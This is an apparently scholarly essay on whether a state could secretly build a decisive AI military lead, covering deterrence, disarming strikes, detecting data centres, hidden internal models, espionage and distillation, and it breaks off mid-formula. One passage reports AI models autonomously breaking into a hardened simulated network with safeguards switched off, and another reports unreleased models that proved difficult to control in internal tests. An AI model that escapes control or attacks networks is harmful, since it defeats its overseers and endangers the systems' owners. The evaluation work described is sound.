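A secret capability can't deter anyone or extract a concession, because nobody gives way to a weapon they don't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told the Americans. Disclosure wouldn't have weakened that device, but it would weaken many real capabilities. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to find. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability.

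As a compromise, a state could announce such a capability without giving details, but its rival may dismiss the announcement as a trick. Proving that the capability is real could show the rival how to defeat it.

Green and Long suggest judging a capability by whether its owner has a substitute and how easily the rival could counter it. One extreme is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It was valuable in a war and seemed fairly easy to counter, so the United States had good reason to hide it. The other extreme is the radio intercepts that Washington released in 1983 after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and Soviet air defence would have been slow and expensive to reform. Releasing the intercepts exposed Soviet lies about the incident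 and did little harm to the American military position.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, apply this reasoning to long peacetime rivalries. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that states have little incentive to disclose secret capabilities. Green and Long think this goes too far, because if a state hides its strength for decades, its rivals spend those years unimpressed by the real balance of power. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that disclosure can win allies and discourage opponents. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that disclosure can lead a rival to waste money on defences against something it only partly understands.

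A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding them false technical information. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes recommends this approach, and points out that total secrecy has a military drawback too, because forces that can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

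Secrecy is most useful to a state that plans to use a capability rather than bargain with it, has no good substitute for it, and expects its rival to find a countermeasure quickly after learning of it. A state planning a fait accompli often meets the first condition, since it doesn't need the rival to fear it until after the seizure. It usually does want to be feared then, so the best time to reveal the capability may be just after the rival has lost the chance to respond.

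A state also has reason to hide an unfinished project because a rival might attack before it is complete. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises a model he developed with Alexandre Debs. If a rival could see perfectly whether a state was investing in a large and rapid gain in power, it would attack to stop the investment. The state would expect this and not invest, so there would be peace. Preventive war over such investments therefore requires uncertainty. A state may be tempted to invest if it can hide the work, and its rival may attack when there is no project to stop.

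## Would a secretly built AI capability work like a land grab?

Whether a secret AI capability would work like a land grab depends on what the leader did with it. The leader might reveal the capability but not use it yet. It might instead use the capability to take something limited, such as a disputed reef, or to disarm the laggard by destroying or disabling its nuclear weapons.

### Revealing, taking and disarming

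Seizing a reef with AI-controlled drones would be an ordinary fait accompli with better equipment. There is no obvious reason Altman's findings wouldn't apply, including that those who seize territory often lose it.

Disarming the laggard would be brute force, because the leader would no longer need the laggard to give in. A Lawfare article on the views of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential essay on superintelligence in 2024, describes two other feared uses. A state with AGI might demand tribute from other nations on pain of annihilation, which would be coercion. Or it might annex large parts of the globe, which would be far too big a gain to count as a fait accompli.

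Revealing a capability without using it is harder to classify. Altman has remarked that a state can also present others with a fait accompli by building nuclear weapons in defiance of outside pressure. North Korea did this when it tested its first bomb in 2006. Its opponents had to choose between attacking and living with the bomb, and they have lived with it. A newly revealed AI capability would be similar if it left the laggard with the same choice. But North Korea's bomb didn't take away anyone else's power to retaliate. A decisive AI capability would, leaving the laggard no real choice. So "fait accompli" describes a revealed capability well only if it is less than decisive.

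A land grab works by taking too little to be worth fighting over, which keeps *x* small in the earlier example. The victim can usually still try to fight, as Britain did for the Falklands. A decisive AI capability works by removing the laggard's power to fight back, which pushes *p* towards zero however much the laggard cares about what it is losing. Altman found that 36% of initial land grabs led to war, but those victims could still fight, so the figure can't be used to estimate what would happen after a decisive capability appeared.

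Land also can't be copied. Only one army can hold a hilltop, and once it has dug in, it can stay there. But a laggard can build or steal an AI system like the leader's, so a leader that stopped improving its AI would soon lose its lead.

### Would the capability be decisive on the day it was revealed?

Aschenbrenner thought so. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't", and he thought a lead of only months could be enough. The reasoning depends on AI taking over AI research. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leader is six months ahead when this happens and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the laggard reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. The gap stays that wide even after the laggard's research speeds up by the same amount.

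Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step would be decisive. They write that people who want their country to race seem to imagine a level of AI that beats every level below it, including the one just before. But a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 and still not dominate one only slightly behind. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, likewise treat the path from AGI to superintelligence as a continuum. This alone doesn't settle much, since a leader might move along a continuum very quickly. Both sides could accept that a large enough lead would be decisive, and they mainly disagree about whether anyone could get one.

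A laggard can stay close to the leader in several ways. Catching up may take fewer resources than pushing ahead, because each further gain at the frontier takes more computing power and data, and because a follower can train its models on the outputs of better ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a follower can also steal the leader's model. They cite a scale of five security levels, on which only the top level would protect a company against a determined effort by a well-resourced state. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. In the example above, a laggard that stole the leader's model at the end of the six months would close most of the five-year gap immediately, if it had the chips and the people to run and improve it.

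Progress gets more expensive when it comes from adding computing power and data, but this may not be true in the same way of progress from better algorithms. If each AI system could find more efficient ways to train the next one, the leader could pull away without building more data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but treat it as an open question, because the improvements might also get smaller with each step.

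Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap, which is hard to achieve because a laggard can keep up in these ways. They also distinguish superintelligence from AGI. A state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as states did with industrial machinery, so inventing it first would matter less.

### How long would it take to turn an idea into a weapon?

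Even a brilliant AI system would need people and machines to carry out its ideas. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Someone would still have to build the factories, organise production, and train forces to use the drones. At each stage, people across the government and armed forces have different goals and know things the others don't. Fearon therefore suspects that the state that used AGI to reform its arms industry would gain the most militarily, and thinks this has more to do with the quality of its government than with its AI.

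A land grab is complete once soldiers occupy the territory, but a finished AI model might be only the start of several years of visible construction, during which the laggard could respond.

Cyber capability is the main exception, because software needs no factory of its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests this capability by having AI models attack simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The institute said it had hardened this network without planting any way in, and that both models did original security research. It put GPT-6.2 Astra's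 median cost at $168 and said that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

The institute also disclosed that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, all of which made the attack easier. Still, the jump between one company's models from no successes to success in every completed run shows that one step can be enough on a particular task, which the "no single step" argument makes seem unlikely. The eight months between the April and December results are also much less time than armed forces usually need to change how they protect themselves.

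But breaking into an undefended company network is much easier than disarming a nuclear power. Fearon argues that a cyberattack on a rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to launch missiles or overthrow the government. States already keep nuclear systems partly disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. They could also protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

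Fearon does allow for one dangerous possibility, that a state might be able to find every enemy intrusion in its own systems and at the same time disable the enemy's military communications and sensors. This could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least in the short run, but in 2025 he didn't know whether it was realistic. The institute's results make the offensive part more plausible. They provide less evidence for the defensive part, and a state that couldn't be sure its own systems were free of intrusions might hesitate to start any complicated operation.

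### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon's main argument is about retaliation. Following Schelling, he holds that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. By the same logic, a leading state whose economy had grown enormously with the help of AGI still couldn't safely invade a laggard that could destroy some of the leader's cities.

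To change this, AGI would have to give the leader either a first strike that disarmed the laggard or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same time, as well as mobile launchers, bombers (some perhaps in the air) and any weapons hidden in buried stores. Fearon stresses that thousands of things would have to go right. For example, if a plan had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole plan would work only 37% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.99% would bring this to 90%. Real plans have backups, so this rough calculation understates the attacker's chances, but even a 10% chance of failure is serious when failure could mean losing several cities.

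Nobody could test the plan either. An air traffic control system is also very complicated, but its operators run it every day and learn from what goes wrong. A disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to make it fail. AGI could run simulations, but these would rest on many assumptions about the enemy, and it would be hard to tell whether the forecasts were good or badly misleading. So the leader might not dare to use a capability that would work.

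A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a sense of how much this uncertainty matters. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is bigger than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose that *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000. If π is 0.99, the prize has to be worth about 11. If π is 0.9, it has to be worth about 112, or ten times as much. A leader that couldn't tell which of these probabilities was right would be taking an enormous gamble.

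The paper itself draws a very different conclusion about AI. It assumes that AGI would give its owner absolute domination, so the loser would have no second strike and *D* would no longer restrain anyone. Fearon disputes exactly that assumption, and the formula can't show which of them is right.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. The laggard could add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also stop relying on missiles. Smugglers move huge amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile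 submarines in Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

Lawfare adds that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards. The first ones contained no computing equipment to hack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* presents a disarming strike by a state with a large technological lead as more plausible, but it also questions whether the state could be certain enough to take the risk.

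Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried. They think AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons might quickly disable command systems. They also point out that even the impression that a state has these abilities could undermine deterrence.

Fearon compares some of this debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If one side of the debate can assume that AGI has any power physics allows, that side can always imagine a way to defeat the latest countermeasure. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but adds that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

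His argument is less convincing about time. He expects states to notice a growing threat and respond to it, but secrecy would take away some of the warning. Moving submarines to a lake or hiding weapons abroad would take years, so a laggard that hadn't seen the capability coming would have to rely on the protections it already had against known threats. Some of these are substantial, such as submarines at sea and weapons with no connection to outside networks.

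### Are there limits that no computer can overcome?

Fearon's case against disarming strikes draws on the work of Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* and finds in it two separate reasons why better computers won't let commanders see everything on a battlefield.

One reason is that information can be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false reports. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what is reliable, and that theory can't come from the reports because they may be wrong. Geist said in an interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear* (2023), that you can't make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

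The other reason is computational. If an analyst has 30 sensor reports and any of them may be false, there are about a billion combinations of true and false reports to consider. With 60 reports, there are about a billion billion. More data can rule out wrong answers, but the work of combining it may grow faster than any realistic increase in computing power. According to Fearon, Geist claims that computer science makes it certain that AGI couldn't solve the tracking problem behind a disarming strike.

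That certainty should be re-examined after October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some problems are, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether yes-or-no choices can be made to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. It held that there is a constant δ greater than zero such that solving every problem with *n* choices takes at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a method whose exponent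 grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Anthropic model had found the core algorithm without human input.

Whether this damages Geist's argument depends on what he needs to assume. In the interview he says only that reasoning under uncertainty is "computationally intractable", and neither Lin nor Fearon is more specific. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved the standard result in this area, that exact reasoning with general networks of probabilities is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. If Geist relies on results like Cooper's, he needs to assume only that P and NP are different. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim, so its refutation does not show that P and NP are the same.

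The practical effect could still be large or small. Suppose the number of steps were 2 to the power of the square root of *n*. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would solve a problem with 2,500 choices in about a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40,000 years for one with 10,000 choices. Both problems would be hopeless if the exponent grew in proportion to *n* at any substantial rate. So problems can remain "intractable" in the mathematician's sense while many real cases become easy.

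The computational argument was open to doubt even before October. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that such results mainly concern methods that must solve every possible version of a problem as it grows without limit. A navy only has to find one enemy's submarines. Lin similarly argues that the computational barrier applies to the worst possible battlefield, which commanders may never face, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. In a disarming strike, though, an approximate answer might miss one submarine, and the enemy would be doing its best to make the problem hard.

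The information argument is stronger, and a new algorithm would not overcome it. A leader could improve its information with more sensors or by breaking into the laggard's communications, but the laggard would try to stop it. Lin notes that the hiding side knows its own forces best and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. The attacker has to plan without knowing those countermeasures.

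AI could help the side that is hiding, too. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine methods such as fake radio signals, deceptive radar images, and physical objects designed to fool an AI system. According to the review, Geist argues that the techniques that might find submarines at sea are also the best tools for hiding them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), examines the contest between hiding and finding and advises the US military to use AI for deception, among other things. A laggard could do the same if its AI was good enough to fool the leader's, but it might not be if the leader's AI was years ahead.

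### What could a leader take without disarming anyone?

If Fearon is right and the laggard keeps its power to retaliate, the leader still couldn't do whatever it liked. An 80,000 Hours interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani begins with the observation that fear of nuclear retaliation has long made it difficult for states to impose their preferences fully on nuclear-armed rivals. Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

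But the laggard won't go that far to protect everything. Fearon thinks that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might be able to seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power in some cases. He compares this advantage to the one drones gave Azerbaijan when it conquered Nagorno-Karabakh, and doesn't think it would be very new.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a more worrying version, in which the leader takes away the laggard's power a little at a time and uses persuasion to influence its decisions. The laggard would still have its missiles, but no single loss would seem worth a nuclear war. The comparison with land grabs fits this version much better than it fits a disarming strike. The leader's advantage would lie in judging how much it could take each time, and the laggard would face the old problem of making a believable threat over something small.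 Geist raises a similar worry in the KBIA interview, that machines might be more ruthless than people at this kind of bargaining. This concerns him more than the possibility that they might be more intelligent.

Fearon also considers a leading state whose AI improves its chances of a disarming strike without making success likely. He doubts that its government would calmly plan such an attack, because the gains would rarely seem worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis, in which each side might fear that the other was about to strike first.

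## Could an AI leader hide how far ahead it is?

A leader probably couldn't hide a large AI project, but it could hide how good its best model is, at least for some months. A rival would want to know whether a project exists, how much computing power it has, how capable its models are, and what it is for. Each of these is harder to observe than the one before, so the rival would know least about the project's capabilities and purpose, which it would need to know to judge whether a decisive capability was close.

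### Finding the project and measuring its computing power

The leading projects are publicly known. American AI companies announce their data centres and sell access to their models. The size of the leading sites supports Katzke and Futerman's view that even a secret project would probably be noticed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, draw about 130 megawatts (MW) of power. Researchers measure AI computing power in "H100-equivalents", where one is any hardware that does the work of one H100. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

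Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can now supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware. That is eight times the power that 100,000 H100s draw, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

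Satellite images can show sites like these being built, along with their power lines and cooling equipment. Infrared images can also suggest that a data centre is operating, because the temperature of one that is running stays within a narrow range all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images alone are enough to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

Cooling equipment can help outsiders estimate how much AI computing power a site holds. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Its buildings look almost identical, but some have far more cooling towers on the roof, which suggests that they hold AI servers, because these give off much more heat than ordinary ones. Cottier and Bye picked out four likely AI buildings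 and used the size and number of their cooling units to estimate a capacity of 286 MW. Water vapour over one tower and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and concluded that the campus was running about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

An estimate based only on the power figure would have been less accurate. At 130 MW per 100,000 chips, 286 MW could run about 220,000 H100s, but one of the four buildings wasn't operating yet, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. Power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity even among American sites. New Carlisle has the most power, but according to Cottier and Bye, Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity.

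Chip production limits how much computing power a state could hide. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and the companies that sell the chips publish accounts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, an estimate based on financial reports and analysts' figures. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A secret Chinese project bigger than the American ones would therefore need a great many foreign chips.

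China uses foreign chips, including rented ones. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026), a Russian trade-press report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power China gets from foreign cloud services this year at about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is about twelve times the estimate for Huawei's campus, and a count of data centres inside China would miss all of it.

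A count of the world's chips also doesn't show where they are. In September 2026 the public database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the January total still held, the other 56% would be more than 8 million H100-equivalents, or about seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. Most of that is presumably used for ordinary commercial work, but someone relying on public information couldn't rule out that some of it belongs to a large project. Intelligence agencies have better sources than a research group that uses satellite images and building permits.

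Human sources can fill some of these gaps. An employee or a supplier may know what is inside a building, and spending on chips and equipment leaves a money trail. Scher and Thiergart note that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to advanced chip design and manufacturing, few enough for an intelligence service to follow.

How much a rival can detect depends mostly on the size of the site. Scher and Thiergart think a search for data centres may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but is much less reliable for small ones. Epoch AI likewise finds sites below 100 MW harder to locate. For the largest sites, it expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

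The United States is also easier to watch than China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15, partly because the biggest tenant doesn't file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies. Outsiders disagree about American sites too, but by much less. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, whereas the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. If the United States leads, the laggard can probably estimate American computing power well.

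### How good is the best model?

Computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI training becomes about three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Even a rival that knew exactly how many chips the leader had would have to guess how good the leader's methods were. The leader may also be unsure what its own models can do, because new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

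The easiest way to find out how good a company's models are is to use them, but this works only for released models. An *internal model* is one that its developer uses but has not released, and it can be well ahead of anything the public has seen. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT, which amazed millions of people even though it ran on a weaker model.

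The gap between internal and public models now seems large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought such models could be released safely. None of the internal models yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

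"Far more powerful" is an imprecise description from anonymous sources, but the companies' published results support it. An unreleased research version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders know about these abilities because the companies chose to publish the results.

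The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, discussed above, shows how a lead can stay hidden for a few days. According to Anthropic's paper, the company's internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its paper the next day. For at least ten days, the public didn't know that Anthropic had a major result in computer science or a model that could find such results.

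The delay may not have been deliberate, since Anthropic's researchers spent time working with Claude to improve the presentation. But nothing forced the company to publish when it did, and a project that wanted to keep such a result secret could have held it for longer. Outsiders wouldn't have noticed the work either. Claude used 14 million output tokens, or very roughly ten million words, to find the algorithm, which is far too little to show up in the power use of a large data centre.

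The same episode suggests that a breakthrough may not stay secret for long if only one developer keeps quiet. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent, and it couldn't have been sure on 16 October that it was first. A government that wanted to hide a breakthrough would have to silence every developer close to making it. But both companies are American, so the coincidence is weak evidence of how far behind China is.

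Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leader's public models are six months ahead of the laggard's, and that the leader holds its models back for eight months before releasing them while the laggard waits only two. The true lead is then twelve months, the six that are visible plus the six-month difference between the delays. The laggard knows its own delay but has to guess the leader's, so it can only estimate the true lead.

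The guess could become much harder. Mills reports a debate inside both companies, and among other AI researchers, about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some want to go further and stop training new ones. Observers in Beijing might find it hard to tell which an American company had done, since either way new public models would stop appearing while the data centres kept running. The employees in this debate are worried about safety, but a Chinese analyst would have to consider less innocent explanations. Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

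### Espionage, leaks and distillation

Foreign spies may be able to discover progress that an AI leader hides from the public. IAPS expects China to follow American AI projects closely, and doubts that American companies' security is good enough to stop it. As noted above, their security is probably also too weak to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that they may need government help to prevent this. Learning how good a model is should be easier than stealing it, because a set of test results or a talkative employee might be enough.

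AI companies have had several known breaches. In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details from employees' discussions about its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Prosecutors said he began copying files in 2022, more than a year before Google found out. Such cases understate how much rivals learn, because they don't include spies who were never caught.

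People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. AI researchers often move straight from one American company to another, and some move to China. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, left in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A government could control its researchers much more tightly, but even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies, despite its wartime security.

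Leaks are common but often vague. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Outsiders spent months guessing whether it was a step towards AGI or something minor. The work appears to have led to o1, a model trained to reason at length, which OpenAI released in September 2024. An attentive rival therefore had about ten months' warning that something was coming, but could not reliably tell what it was.

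Information also leaks from Chinese companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's computing infrastructure and model training, and about Huawei's hardware. The remarks were unusually specific, but judging what DeepSeek could do still required comparing them with technical papers and supply-chain data.

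A laggard can also learn from the leader's models by training its own on their outputs, which is called *distillation*. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). It isn't clear how much this has helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

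Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, limits how long a leader can keep an advantage from a model it sells. It does much less to limit an advantage from an internal model, because rivals can't train on outputs they never see. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would lose a way of catching up and their best way of measuring how far behind they were. Mills notes that companies might instead sell products that draw on a model without releasing the model itself. Rivals could learn something from those products, though probably less than from using the model directly.

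*China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and American AI companies moved in November to restrict distillation, chip smuggling and China's use of rented chips all at once. Parekh thinks this could extend the American lead from between three and six months to about nine. The leader would then have more to hide, and tighter restrictions on distillation would make it harder for the laggard to judge the size of the lead.

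### What is the project for?

A project's purpose is harder to observe than its size or results. Inspectors can learn a lot about a uranium plant's purpose by measuring its enrichment level, because bombs need more highly enriched uranium than most power stations do. There is no similar measurement for an AI project's purpose. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network are general-purpose and can also write business software. Training a model to do either task better can easily improve its performance on the other.

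Outsiders also have difficulty telling what a data centre is doing at any given time. Epoch AI points out that a site can run many jobs at once or be divided among several users. Scher and Thiergart think outside measurements such as power use would probably not be enough to identify the type of work if a state was trying to mislead its rivals. They see more promise in inspections and other forms of verification, but these need the leader's cooperation.

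Even a spy with full access to the leader's best model might not learn how the leader intended to use it. A government can build a capability for one reason and use it for another, and it may not have decided how to use a model that is still in training. A laggard could steal a war plan only if the leader had already made one.

Preparations to use AI in war would be easier to notice, at least if they involved physical weapons like Fearon's drone swarms. Outsiders would see much less of a cyber operation, and a laggard would have the most trouble telling a commercial project from a military one in that case.

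### Misjudging work that is public

AI progress can surprise a rival even when nobody has hidden it. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later, as investors took in the news, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, the largest one-day loss for any company at that time.

DeepSeek had given plenty of warning. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. Many people in the American industry had assumed that Chinese companies were further behind. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in December that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up within six months.

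DeepSeek's V3 report put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, and many people then mistook this for the cost of developing a frontier model. The report said that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. So within a few weeks, people working from public documents had both underestimated DeepSeek's abilities and exaggerated how cheaply it had achieved them.

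China could misjudge the United States in a similar way. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might follow American progress closely and still not realize that it was leading to superintelligence. A breakthrough in algorithms could also catch China off guard, although IAPS thinks this would be surprising because progress has usually been steady. Good espionage would help China learn about current projects, but even with an accurate picture of a new model, its leaders would not know what the model would let the United States do.

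## How does the fear of an unseen finish shorten the laggard's time to act?

Suppose the laggard expects the leader to finish a decisive capability in 24 months, and a strike on the project would take 3 months to prepare. If the laggard can follow the work, it can wait 21 months before it starts preparing. If it can't, and the earliest finish it considers credible is 9 months away, it must start preparing within 6 months to be sure of acting in time.

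The laggard's *window* is the time in which it can still act against the project with some hope of success. Here the window has shrunk by 15 months, although the leader isn't working any faster and the laggard's best guess is still 24 months. Because the laggard can't watch the project, it also never learns when the work is running late, so it can't use the extra time. The problem may be especially bad for AI, because forecasts vary so much that the earliest credible date can be years before the expected one.

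However, a government needn't insist on being sure. Striking now means certain conflict, and a small risk of an early finish may be better than that. How much risk the laggard should accept depends on what it would lose by waiting too long. Political scientists have worked out much of the relevant theory by studying wars between rising and declining states.

### Why a declining state may not want to wait

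Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, extends the problem of states A and B to an endless series of periods. In each one, A imposes a division of the disputed good by fait accompli, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A would win a war now with probability *p*₁. From the next period on it would win with a higher probability, *p*₂. A war costs B a single payment of *c*, and the whole good is worth 1 per period. Both states value the next period slightly less than this one, by a discount factor δ. (If δ is 0.95, a gain next period is worth 95% of the same gain now.) B attacks immediately if

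δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

For example, let *p*₁ be 0.5, *p*₂ be 0.9, *c* be 1 and δ be 0.95. The left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.0025, so B attacks. The good is worth 20 in total, so fighting now gives B 9 on average (half of 20, minus the cost of 1). If B waits, A can take 95% of the good in every later period, so B would get only 1.95 in total even if A gave B everything in the first period.

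The cost of war hardly affects B's decision whether to fight now. B avoids that cost by waiting, but a stronger A will demand more because it knows B still wants to avoid it. If B could bind itself to fight later rather than accept those demands, its bargaining power wouldn't fall and it wouldn't need to fight now.

Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Similarly, a laggard could be convinced that the leader would never start a war and still want to stop the leader's AI project, because once the project was finished, the leader could dictate terms in every dispute between them.

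Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Let *M*₁ be what the rising state could secure for itself by force, *M*₂ what the declining state could secure, and *V* the total value of what they are dividing. Bargaining breaks down if

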